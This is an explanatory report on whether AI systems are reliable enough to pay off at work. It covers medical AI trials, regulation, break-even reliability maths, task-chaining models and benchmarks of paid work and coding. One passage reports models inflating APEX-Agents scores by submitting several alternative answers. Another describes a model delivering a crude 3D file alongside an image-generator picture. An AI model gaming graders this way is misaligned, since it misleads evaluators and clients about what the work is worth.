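A fair test of a sepsis prediction tool has to use only predictions made before the doctor acts. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) tested Epic's tool this way on some 77,000 hospital stays. The tool scored 0.62 on predictions made before patients met the formal criteria for sepsis. It did about as well as guessing when the researchers also excluded predictions made after doctors had begun to respond. Epic had by then revised the tool, dropping antibiotic orders as an input and advising hospitals to train it on their own patients.

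### A trial that tested the whole procedure

Breast screening in Sweden provides much better evidence, because researchers tested AI as part of a working service. Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to either ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), or screening with AI. In the AI group, software first rated the risk of cancer from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read each mammogram rated 9 or below, and two read each one rated 10.

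Gommers and colleagues published the full results in The Lancet in January 2026.

| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The third row is calculated from the first two, since 338 is 80.5% of 420 and 262 is 73.8% of 355. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI cut the number of readings by 44%. The software saved radiologists work and helped them find more cancers without raising more false alarms.

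It is less certain whether women live longer as a result. Some cancers grow too slowly to ever cause harm, so finding more of them doesn't help. The number of cancers that appear between screenings is a better measure of benefit, because those cancers tend to be more dangerous. They were 12% less common with AI, but a difference of 11 cases could easily be due to chance. The researchers had set out to show that AI was no more than 20% worse on this measure, and they succeeded.

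The savings may not carry over to other countries. In the United States a single radiologist normally reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading to remove. The trial also took nearly five years from the first patient to the final paper, partly because the researchers had to wait two years to see which cancers screening had missed, and better software can't shorten that wait.

### What approval, liability and payment do

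The need for approval delays some deployments. California's DMV issues a permit for a driverless service only once it is satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk, and a company needs fresh approval before it expands into new areas, according to a letter to Waymo from the state's utilities commission (CPUC, 2026). But rules can also open a market. In 2026 California began to allow tests of heavy driverless trucks, and Aurora, which was already testing in Texas, welcomed the change, according to *Driverless cars can now get citations* (ABC7 News, 2026). The same rules let local officials keep driverless cars out of an area during an emergency, which may make cities more willing to accept the cars.

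American law treats software that analyses medical images as a device, so it needs the FDA's permission. For most products, the manufacturer gets permission by showing that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, often without a trial that follows patients. A major change normally requires a new application, which suits AI badly because developers update their models often. Under guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA can instead approve a manufacturer's plan for future changes in advance, including how it will test them. In January 2026 the agency relaxed its guidance on software that advises doctors, but software that analyses images is still regulated as a device.

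Epic's predictor spread to hundreds of hospitals without FDA authorisation. Without a review, hospitals could adopt the tool faster, but each had to find out for itself whether it worked, and few had the staff to do a study like Michigan's. A review that required results from outside hospitals might have caught the problem before doctors had to deal with thousands of false alarms.

The European Union's AI Act adds duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. These systems include most AI in medical devices that already need an outside body's approval. As passed in 2024, the Act set the duties to begin in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027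 and August 2028, respectively. The Act mostly leaves cars to existing vehicle law.

Liability affects how doctors use a tool after it is approved. In an experiment Bernstein and colleagues published in 2025, mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had used no AI, and 73% did when AI had flagged the bleed. If a tool raises many false alarms, radiologists therefore have a reason to follow up every one, which uses up the time the tool was meant to save.

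A supplier can remove that worry by taking on the risk itself, as the maker of IDx-DR did when it accepted liability for the system's diagnoses. IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in 2018, checks photographs of the eye for diabetic damage and gives a result without a specialist reading them. American insurers have had a specific billing code for this kind of test since 2021, so clinics can charge for using it. Even so, Wu and colleagues (2023) found only about 15,000 claims for AI diagnosis of diabetic eye disease in a large set of American insurance records running to mid-2023. Clear liability and a billing code made the product easier to buy, but clinics still had to fit it into their appointments and find enough patients to cover its cost.

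Payment can also spread a tool that doesn't help, so wide adoption doesn't show that a tool works. The FDA approved an older kind of software for marking suspicious areas on mammograms in 1998, and Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began paying extra for its use in 2002. Within a decade, radiologists were using it on about three quarters of mammograms. Lehman and colleagues (2015) compared about 496,000 mammograms read with the software and 130,000 read without it. Radiologists found 85.3% of cancers with it and 87.3% without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

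## How reliable must an AI system be before it pays to use it?

Without a subsidy like Medicare's payments for mammogram software, a firm has to weigh the money an AI system saves against the cost of its mistakes. The break-even success rate depends mostly on how much a mistake costs and how much it costs to catch one, so the same system can be reliable enough for one job and far too unreliable for another.

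### With and without a check

Suppose a person does a task for $10, and a mistake that nobody notices costs the firm $500. An AI system does the same task for almost nothing and gets it right with probability p. If nobody checks its work, mistakes cost an average of 500(1 − p) per task, and using the system pays when

500(1 − p) < 10, or p > 1 − 10/500 = 98%

An AI system's reliability threshold is the success rate above which using it costs less than the alternative. A system that is right 95% of the time can still fall below this threshold if it saves $10 per task before mistakes but its mistakes cost an average of $25 per task.

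Now suppose someone can check each output for $2, the check catches every mistake, and a person redoes the failures for $10 each. The average cost becomes 2 + 10(1 − p), and using the system pays when

2 + 10(1 − p) < 10, or p > 2/10 = 20%

The $500 no longer matters because no mistake gets through. The saving now depends on how the verification cost, the time or money needed to check whether an output is right, compares with the cost of doing the task by hand. If checking cost $10, even a perfect system would save nothing. Programmers can often run automatic tests in seconds, but a lawyer who wants to be sure that a memo has missed no relevant case may have to repeat the research.

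Checking is still worthwhile when the system's success rate passes 98%. Skipping the check saves the firm $2 a task, but each mistake then costs $500 instead of the $10 needed to redo the work. Skipping it therefore saves money only if fewer than 2 in 490 outputs are wrong, a success rate above 99.6%. In this example, the firm should do the work by hand below 20%, use the system with checks between 20% and 99.6%, and use it without checks above 99.6%. The 98% threshold applies only where checking is impossible or too expensive.

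### When people err and checks miss

If the person in the example also makes an unnoticed mistake 1% of the time, doing the task by hand costs $15 once those mistakes are counted, and the threshold for unattended use falls to 97%. The AI can be less accurate than the person and still save money, because the saved wage covers the cost of the extra mistakes. But this calculation includes only the firm's costs, and the mistakes may harm its customers or patients.

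A machine's mistake can also cost more than a person's. If bad publicity would bring the firm's total cost for an AI error to $2,000, the threshold for unattended use rises to 99.25%, above the person's own accuracy. Public demands that driverless cars be far safer than human drivers raise the required reliability in the same way.

Imperfect checks change the result much more. If the check catches a share d of the AI's mistakes, and people again make none, the average cost of using the system is

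2 + (1 − p) × [10d + 500(1 − d)]

| Share of mistakes the check catches | Success rate above which the system pays |
|---|---|
| 100% | 20% |
| 99% | 46% |
| 90% | 86% |
| 50% | 97% |

If the check misses one mistake in a hundred, the threshold more than doubles, and a check that misses half is barely useful. Rejecting correct outputs raises the threshold far less here. If the check caught every mistake but rejected a tenth of the correct outputs, the threshold would rise only from 20% to 22%.

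A firm needs to know how often its reviewers miss the system's mistakes, and it can find out by planting some in the outputs they check. The miss rate may rise as the system improves, because a reviewer who finds one mistake in a thousand outputs has little reason to keep looking hard.

### Errors over many steps

An agent that books a business trip or fixes a software fault takes many steps, and a mistake in any of them can ruin the result. If each of n steps succeeds with probability s, and failures are independent of each other, the task succeeds with probability sⁿ. With twenty steps at 99% each, that is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. To complete the same twenty-step task 99% of the time, the agent needs a success rate of about 99.95% on each step, or one failure in 2,000.

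Catching mistakes after each step makes an agent much more reliable. Suppose an agent fails at 1% of steps, a check catches 90% of those failures, and the agent retries until the step passes. Only about one step in 1,000 then goes wrong unnoticed, and the success rate over 20 steps rises from 82% to about 98%, even though the agent is no better at any single step. This is why agents can do long software tasks, where automatic tests find many faults, more easily than their raw error rates suggest. Some steps can't be retried, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

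Assuming that steps fail independently is a strong assumption. At the other extreme, an agent might misread one request in a hundred and get every step of that task wrong, while doing all other tasks perfectly. It would then succeed on 99% of steps and 99% of whole tasks. Retrying would not fix the failures, because the agent would repeat the same misreading. Real agents' success rates on whole tasks probably fall between 82% and 99%. Time-horizon studies measure how fast these rates fall as tasks get longer.

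### O-ring production

Economists have studied work of this kind since 1993, when Michael Kremer published his O-ring theory, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In an O-ring model, output is the product of the quality of each task, so one worthless task makes the output worthless. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, from the newsletter aleximas, gives the example of a cook who follows most but not all of the steps in a recipe. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025) applies the same rule to a firm, multiplying its workers' outputs together to get the firm's output.

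Because the qualities multiply, improving one task is worth more when the others go well. Suppose a job has one step for an AI and one for a person. Raising the AI's success rate from 90% to 99% adds nine percentage points to the job's success rate if the person never fails, but only 4.5 if the person fails half the time. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes the economist David Autor, who made the general point in 2015 that when automation makes some steps more reliable, the remaining human steps become more valuable.

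In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) add a worker who has a fixed amount of time to divide among tasks. Once a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on the rest. For example, a worker has ten hours for five tasks, and each hour spent on a task adds 0.4 to its quality. Two hours on each gives a quality of 0.8, and output is the product of the five qualities, 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. If a machine does one task, the worker can spend 2.5 hours on each of the other four and raise their quality to 1. Output then equals the machine's quality, so the firm gains as long as that quality is above 0.33, even though the worker's quality on the same task was 0.8.

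That result depends heavily on assuming that quality rises in proportion to time. If the extra half hour raised quality on the other tasks only from 0.8 to 0.85, the machine would need a quality of about 0.63. The example also leaves out the cost of the machine.

In Gans and Goldfarb's model, automating one task changes the gain from automating the others. A firm may therefore do best by automating several tasks at once, even if the machines have improved smoothly. The worker's pay can rise while the worker still does some of the tasks, because those tasks now limit output. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores, which add up tasks as if they were separate, overstate how many workers AI will displace.

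There are other reasons to expect sudden change. aleximas points out that a firm that automates one of a worker's 20 tasks still has to employ the worker, while automating the last task saves the whole salary. *Workflows and Automation* assumes that doing a task makes people better at related ones. Workers may therefore keep doing some tasks that a machine could do, so automating the first few in a group adds little to output and automating the rest adds more.

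### One check for several steps

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, add the time people spend checking AI output to this kind of model. A firm's work is a sequence of steps, each done by a person or an AI. If the AI does several steps in a row, which they call a chain, a person checks only the final output. If that output is wrong, the AI starts the chain again. The expected human time for a chain is the time to prompt and check one attempt, divided by the probability that every step succeeds.

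Their example has three steps. The times below are in minutes, though any unit would do.

| Step | Time by hand | Time to prompt and check the AI once | AI success rate | Cheapest method for this step alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | By hand, 25 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | By hand, 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | AI, 4.4 |

Choosing the best method for each step separately takes 35.4 minutes. Giving all three steps to the AI takes 4/(0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 minutes. The AI gets the whole chain right only about a quarter of the time, but each attempt takes four minutes to check. The firm should use AI even for the step at which it usually fails, because having a person do that step would break the chain and require the slow check on step 1 again.

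The order of the work matters as well. Suppose a job has two steps, each of which takes eight minutes by hand or six minutes to prompt and check, and the AI succeeds at each 70% of the time. Using the AI on either step alone would take an average of 8.6 minutes, counting retries, so doing the step by hand is faster. If the two steps are next to each other, one check covers both, and the pair takes an average of 12.2 minutes instead of 16. In an earlier version of the paper, Demirer and colleagues compare lecturing with tutoring. A lecturer can hand over research, slides and examples together while preparing, but a tutor needs similar material in the middle of a conversation with a student, so there is less to hand over at once.

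Chains also help explain why firms may see no benefit from AI for years and then a large one. The table below uses the same pair of neighbouring steps and varies only the AI's success rate.

| AI success rate on each step | Cheapest method for the pair | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | By hand | 16.0 minutes |
| 60% | By hand | 16.0 minutes |
| 70% | AI chain | 12.2 minutes |
| 80% | AI chain | 9.4 minutes |
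| 90% | AI chain | 7.4 minutes |

Raising reliability from 50% to 60% saves no time, but the next ten points save nearly four minutes. At about 61%, the firm goes from using AI for neither step to using it for both. A benchmark that tested each step separately would show steady progress throughout.

The model assumes that attempts are independent, that running the AI costs nothing extra, and that checking the end of a long chain takes no longer than checking its last step. It also assumes that checks catch every mistake. In the three-step example, most attempts are wrong. If the final check caught only 90% of the wrong ones, about 22% of the outputs that passed would be wrong, because each retry is another chance for a wrong output to pass. Mistakes made early in a chain may be especially hard to see at the end. For example, a reader can tell that a report is badly written more easily than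 that it uses the wrong data.

Demirer and colleagues tested some of the model's predictions by combining exposure scores, Anthropic's records of how people use Claude, and the order of steps in each kind of work. They took the order from business processes that practitioners had documented and, for O*NET occupations, from a language model. Steps done by AI were next to each other more often than expected by chance. People were more likely to use AI for a given step in workflows where they also used it for the neighbouring steps. They used AI for fewer of the steps suited to it when those steps were more scattered.

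This is evidence that neighbouring steps matter, but not that they matter because they reduce the work of checking. Neighbouring steps often use the same files and software, so someone who has already opened Claude for one may keep using it for the next. The usage records also come from one company's product, and they don't show how long people spent checking or which errors they missed.

### Why averages mislead

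A single success rate is hard to use if the system does well on one request and badly on another that looks much the same. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) treats this unevenness as an information problem. In the model, tasks lie along a line, and the AI has the right answer at scattered points. It has to estimate the answers between those points, so its errors tend to be largest in the middle of wide gaps.

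Gans compares the known points to the pylons of a bridge. Suppose the spans between pylons alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge walks 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones. Weighted by distance walked, the average span is therefore 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8, or 6.8 metres. A walker who considers an average above 6 metres unsafe should stay off the bridge, even though the simple average is only 5 metres.

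Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. Bus passengers experience it when buses run irregularly, because more people arrive during a long gap than a short one. If the AI's known points are scattered completely at random, the average task falls in a gap twice as long as the average gap. Gans therefore wants benchmark scores weighted by the tasks users face.

Doubling the number of pylons cuts the spans to 1 and 4 metres, and the average span under the walker falls to 3.4 metres. The bridge now meets the 6-metre safety standard, but 80% of the walk is still on the long spans. In the model, a larger AI system likewise makes smaller errors everywhere, but its errors remain just as uneven relative to their average.

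Knowing which tasks an AI is likely to get wrong can be worth more than a higher average accuracy. In the example of the $10 task with no checking, suppose an AI is right 99.9% of the time on 60 of every 100 tasks and 90% of the time on the other 40. Its average is about 96%, so a firm should not use it unless the firm can tell the two kinds of task apart. A firm that can would give the AI only the 60 easier tasks and save $9.50 on each, or $570 in all. A rival system that is right 98.5% of the time on every task would save only $250 across all 100.

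Gans's model gives a similar result. When an AI system is just reliable enough for a user who can't see its weak spots to break even, a user who could see them perfectly would get about a third of the value of an error-free system. Below that level, a slight improvement in average reliability is worth nothing to the user who can't see the weak spots, because they still won't adopt the AI. Far above it, knowing the weak spots adds little because few tasks are worth avoiding.

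Real users don't know exactly where an AI system is weak, so they have to learn from experience or rely on signals such as the system's stated confidence, which may be wrong. Gans finds that learning is slow when tasks differ in many ways, because success on one task is then little evidence that the system will succeed on the next.

The inspection paradox also depends on the assumption that users' tasks are spread evenly along the line. A customer-service team that mostly gets the same few questions may find that the AI does better than its average if it has seen those questions many times. A 2023 field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, which Gans cites, provides some evidence that AI performance is uneven. AI helped management consultants with some realistic tasks and made their work worse on others that seemed similar. The experiment did not measure how often users run into these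 weak spots in ordinary work, and the model's threshold depends on that frequency.

### The rising cost of accuracy

A firm whose system falls short of the threshold can pay to improve it, but each improvement tends to cost more than the last. Li and colleagues measured this as part of estimating how much computer-vision work is worth automating. They adapted an existing image-recognition model to new tasks under 80 combinations of task difficulty, data, model size and amount of training.

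Li and colleagues then converted accuracy into saved labour. They reason that an AI saves a person time by narrowing down the possible answers. If a biologist has to identify an animal from 500 equally likely species and the AI cuts the list to five, it has removed about three quarters of the uncertainty, by the standard measure from information theory. They assume that it also saves about three quarters of the biologist's time.

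For a simple choice between two categories, a small model could replace 80% of the human time. A larger model, trained with four times as much data and 100 times as much computation, could replace 91%. With 500 categories, the same increase in data and computation raised the share from 35% to 75%, a much larger gain than on the simpler task.

Partial automation can be the cheapest choice when building costs rise with the share of a task that a system does. Suppose each firm pays $100,000 a year in wages for a task. Building a system that does 80% of the task costs $20,000 a year, one that does 91% costs $40,000, and one that does all of it costs $150,000. The table adds these invented building costs to the remaining wages and ignores running costs.

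| Firms sharing the system | Total cost at 80% | Total cost at 91% | Total cost at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40,000 | $49,000 | $150,000 |
| 10 | $220,000 | $130,000 | $150,000 |
| 100 | $2,020,000 | $940,000 | $150,000 |

One firm should automate 80% of the task and keep people for the rest. Ten firms together should automate 91%, and a hundred should automate all of it.

Li and colleagues' estimates follow the same pattern. When each firm builds its own system, partial automation accounts for 8.4% of the pay for vision tasks and full automation for 2.4%. If one system serves the whole economy, full automation rises to 95.8%. They conclude that partial automation is often the best long-run outcome, but their figures support this mainly where firms can't share systems. Millions of users already share general-purpose AI models, but firms still have to connect a model to their own records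 and test it on their own work, so the truth is somewhere between the two cases.

The experiments support the claim that accuracy gets more expensive as it increases, at least for sorting images. Li and colleagues' formula also predicted results that were not used to fit it. But their largest model was tiny by 2026 standards, with 88 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and they argue only by analogy that language models follow the same pattern. The link between uncertainty and working time comes largely from psychology experiments on reactions, reading and simple choices. These experiments did not test whether the link holds for a whole job, where a person may need to look at the entire scan again even after the AI has narrowed down the diagnosis.

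They also set the required accuracy to match workers' typical error rate, as estimated by people familiar with each job, regardless of what a mistake costs. By the $10 task calculation, this standard is too strict when mistakes are cheap, because a firm can save money with a system less accurate than its staff, and too lax when a machine's mistake costs much more than a person's.

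## Do benchmark gains carry over to real work?

A firm that knows what success rate it needs from an AI system must also find out what rate the system would reach on the firm's own work. Benchmark scores are usually the first evidence it has. Since 2025, several benchmarks have replaced exam questions with tasks that people are paid to do, and scores on them have risen very fast. Studies of how much AI helps people at work take longer and are rarer, and some of their results have differed greatly from what benchmark scores at the time suggested.

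### Three benchmarks of paid work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) compiles 240 freelance projects, such as animating an advertisement or drawing a floor plan. Most came from freelancers, who sold the brief, the input files and the work they had delivered. The projects had taken 28.9 hours on average, though half took less than 11.5, and the average price was $633.

An AI agent gets the same brief and files as the freelancer. Three people compare its work with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%, or six projects. About 36% of the agents' deliverables were incomplete and 18% had corrupted files. Some videos ran for eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

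OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers office work more broadly, with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their own work. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average. Other experts in the same occupation compare the AI's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and say which they prefer. On the 220 public tasks, they judged that the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, 47.6% of the time produced work as good as or better than the professional's.

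*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark from Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to write tasks and data for AI developers. Teams of bankers, consultants and lawyers acted out 33 client projects for five to ten days each, producing an average of 166 files per project. The professionals then wrote 480 tasks that require an agent to find the right material in those files, and estimated that each would take a person 1.8 hours on average. An AI model grades the result against a list of about four requirements, and the agent has to meet all of them. In January 2026 the top score was 24.0%.

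| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Past freelance projects | Experts, from their own work | Experts, from simulated projects |
| Average human time | 28.9 hours | About 7 hours | About 1.8 hours |
| Grading | People compare with a freelancer's work | Experts compare blind with a professional's work | AI model checks a list of requirements |
| First top score | 2.5% (October 2025) | 47.6% (October 2025) | 24.0% (January 2026) |
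| Recent top score | 41.3% (November 2026) | 74% (February 2026) | 84.2% (November 2026) |

### From 2.5% to 41.3%

Scores on the Remote Labor Index barely rose at first. The leader in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 4.2%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from mid-2026, put GPT-5.5 at 6.3%, Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives 21.3% for Opus 5.5 and 41.3% for Fable 5.2, which came out in November. Fable 5.2's score amounts to about 99 of the 240 projects, whereas the best agent thirteen months earlier could complete six.

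Better models account for only part of the rise, because the testers also improved the conditions. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, notes that the first agents had an hour per project and little professional software. By mid-2026 agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised each draft until it approved one or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety published no results for the 2025 models under the new conditions, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from better models and how much from better conditions. The distinction matters little to a firm deciding what to buy today, since it can use a good scaffold too, but it matters a great deal to anyone extending the trend, because any gain from raising a one-hour limit to 24 hours happens only once.

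The testers capped spending at $150 per project for Fable 5. If every project had reached the cap, each acceptable result would have cost about $950 (150/0.158, since 15.8% of results were acceptable), more than the average freelancer charged. The actual cost was lower because most projects finished within the cap, and a client could save more by giving the model only the kinds of work it does well. But someone would have to check every result to find the one in six that was acceptable.

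An AI judge can't yet do that checking. The Center for AI Safety built one and tuned it until it agreed with people about the overall success rate of earlier models. For two newer models, it reported success rates of 17.9% and 18.8%, when human judges had found 6.3% and 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered a crude 3D model of a redesigned bathroom alongside a good-looking picture made with an image generator. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and AI judges are bad at operating such software for the same reason that AI workers are. The judge did put the models in nearly the right order.

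The newest GDPval scores come from AI judges as well. Brand and Burnham put the top score under the original method, which uses human experts, at 74% in February 2026, for GPT-5.2 Pro. In November, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* listed a score of 88.3% for Opus 5.5 on the public tasks, but according to Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology* this is an average mark from an AI judge, so the 14-point difference does not measure progress. Artificial Analysis also ranks Opus 5.5 first, using a version of GDPval that compares models only with each other, not with human professionals.

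Mercor has also added 132 new tasks in the style of GDPval, and Opus 5.5 scored 75.8% on them, lower than on the original tasks. Either the new tasks are harder, or developers have, deliberately or not, fitted their models to the original tasks, which have been public for a year. A firm's own work is also new to the model, so the lower score is probably the better guide to how the model will perform there.

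In July 2026, Mercor discovered that models were gaining points on APEX-Agents by giving several answers at once, according to *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026). A banker who values a company has to pick one method, but a model could submit two valuations, one based on the mean and one on the median, and the judge gave credit if either was right. The September version gives no credit for such answers, and some older models lost more than 20 points under the new rule.

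The same revision cut the benchmark to 240 tasks and made them clearer, which raised scores overall. Claude Fable 5.1 led with 68.6% in September, and Gemini 4 Carbon reached 84.2% in November. The climb from 24.0% is therefore partly due to the change in the test, but much of it must be real, since Mercor reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash had already reached 49.6% before the revision. Agents are also less consistent than the headline scores suggest. In September, the most consistent model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 56.3% of the tasks on all four attempts.

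### What the tasks leave out

In all three benchmarks, the agent reads one set of instructions, works alone and hands in the result. Brand and Burnham point out that people seldom work like this. Clients change the brief after seeing a draft, and employees have to know the company's policies and their boss's preferences. The Remote Labor Index and GDPval also supply only the files the task needs. APEX-Agents mixes in duplicates and unrelated projects, which is closer to what's on an office computer, although it is hard to know how realistic the clutter is.

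Patwardhan and colleagues rewrote GDPval prompts to less than half their length, leaving out hints such as where in the files to find a figure. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Newer models vary in how often they look for missing context. In APEX-Agents 1.1, where some instructions appear only in old messages, Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the messages on 93% of its runs, but two other models did so on only about 15%.

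Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that depends on other people, such as tutoring, which requires a client, and project management, which requires a team. They also excluded work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. An agent could therefore score 100% and still be unable to do any of these kinds of work.

But benchmarks can understate ability too. Brand and Burnham thought weak scaffolds were holding the agents back. Photoshop doesn't run on the Linux desktop that the Remote Labor Index used, so agents had to use less capable programs. APEX-Agents gave its agents 79 tools, many of which wrapped ordinary Python libraries that the models probably already knew how to use. The professionals who wrote its tasks had also adjusted them to be hard for the models of the time, so a low score in January 2026 didn't mean agents would fail that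 often on a banker's typical tasks.

Brand and Burnham expected progress on the three benchmarks to track real usefulness, but more for delegating individual tasks than for replacing whole jobs. That still seems right. However, they also expected the Remote Labor Index to take the longest to reach its ceiling, and its top score has since risen tenfold.

### The cost of checking

GDPval includes an estimate of how much time its scores would save. GPT-5 produced its work about 90 times as fast as a professional. Patwardhan and colleagues then assumed that the professional reviews the result and, if it is not good enough, does the task from scratch. On average the model took about 4.5 minutes, the review took 109 minutes and the task took a professional 404 minutes. The model's work was good enough 39% of the time, so the expected time is

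4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

The 90-fold speedup shrinks to 1.12-fold, or 1.39-fold if the professional keeps asking the model to try again until the work is acceptable. With GPT-4o, which succeeded 12.5% of the time, trying the model once made the work slower.

By these figures, trying the model once on this kind of work saves time only if its success rate is above 113.5/404, or 28%. At a success rate of 74%, with the same times, the speedup factor would be about 1.8. A model that never failed would reach only about 3.6, because review alone takes more than a quarter as long as the task. Once a model is well past the 28% threshold, a firm may gain more from making its work quicker to check than from a better model.

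The estimate is probably too pessimistic in treating all losing work as unusable. The experts most often called GPT-5's losing work acceptable but weaker, and a professional could have fixed it. But the estimate also leaves out the harm from serious mistakes, which probably makes it too optimistic in that respect. About 3% of the losing work would have been catastrophic in real use, for instance a wrong diagnosis. If 61% of the model's work loses, that is nearly 2 in every 100 tasks.

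### Code that passes its tests

Software offers the best check on automatic scoring because open-source projects already have maintainers who review each proposed change, or patch, and decide whether it is usable before merging it. SWE-bench Verified, a widely quoted coding benchmark, has 500 real problems from 12 such projects and counts a problem as solved if the patch passes the project's automatic tests.

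METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, first compared automatic scoring with human review in August 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from open-source projects and passed the tests 38% of the time, but METR's reviewers would not have merged any of its patches as they stood. Common faults were missing tests, missing documentation and untidy code. The tasks required large changes, averaging more than 500 lines in the human version. METR's own staff judged the patches, and the study tested only one model.

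In a larger study, METR (2026) paid four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects to review 296 patches for 95 problems, written by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. As a control, the maintainers also reviewed 47 patches that people had written and the projects had merged. Nobody told them which patches were which.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so their judgement was stricter or less consistent than the original decisions. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 68%. For example, if maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 50%. The automatic scores were 35 percentage points higher than the scores based on the maintainers' decisions before this adjustment, and 24 points higher after it. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

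Some rejected patches only broke the project's conventions, but others damaged existing code or did not fix the problem. METR also checked whether the gap was growing, but the result depended on which models it included.

METR made approval easier for the agents by telling the maintainers, who normally insist on tests, to ignore missing ones. But it also gave each agent only one attempt, while a human contributor gets comments and tries again. METR does not claim that the agents could not write acceptable code, and thinks better prompting might fix many of the faults. A firm will still spend staff time on any comments it has to give the agents.

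Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that people write them to check one particular change, so they may reject a different solution that works equally well. METR looked for such cases in a sample of 27 problems and found one. For these models, then, the tests wrongly accepted far more patches than they wrongly rejected.

SWE-bench Verified now leaves little room to distinguish strong models. In November 2026 Opus 5.5 solved 98.2% of it. Mercor reports that the same model scored 54.6% on FrontierCode, a set of 150 tasks that maintainers built to judge whether a patch is fit to merge. The grading may explain only part of the gap, because the tasks also differ. Familiarity with the benchmark problems may explain some of it too. Fable 5 solved 95.9% of the original SWE-bench problems but 78.7% of a new set from Mercor.

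### Developers with and without AI

METR's best-known result is now dated, but it is still a striking example of real-world experience contradicting benchmarks. In the first half of 2025, 16 experienced developers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to save them 24% of their time. Tasks took 19% longer when they could use it (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Afterwards, they still believed it had saved them 20%.

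At that time, the best models could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified tasks on their own. The later study with the maintainers makes the slowdown a little less puzzling, since a patch that passes its tests but still needs an hour of repair may save an expert no time.

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no change, so either result could be due to chance.

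METR itself calls these data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. For example, if AI halves the time for three of a developer's ten equally long tasks and makes no difference to the other seven, the true saving is 15%. If the developer holds back those three, the trial measures no saving.

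One participant in METR's first trial admits in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* to holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. This problem grew worse in the second trial, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Some developers also worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard for them to say how long a task had taken. One developer finished none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI.

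METR concludes that developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data are only very weak evidence of how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) starts from an overall speed-up of about 6% and finds a range of 5% to 25% depending on the context. To see what the missing tasks and developers might have added, it also tries assumptions that deliberately favour AI, which give a speed-up of 20%.

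People's own estimates are much higher. In a May 2026 survey, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI (METR, 2026). Their estimates of the change in the value of their work were lower, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's staff gave the lowest answers of any group, possibly because they remembered how wrong the developers of 2025 had been about their own productivity. The survey still has some value, since the people who gain most are the ones the trial could not recruit. But a threefold gain in speed and a trial result of 4% are so far apart that neither is a reliable estimate of the effect on a typical developer.

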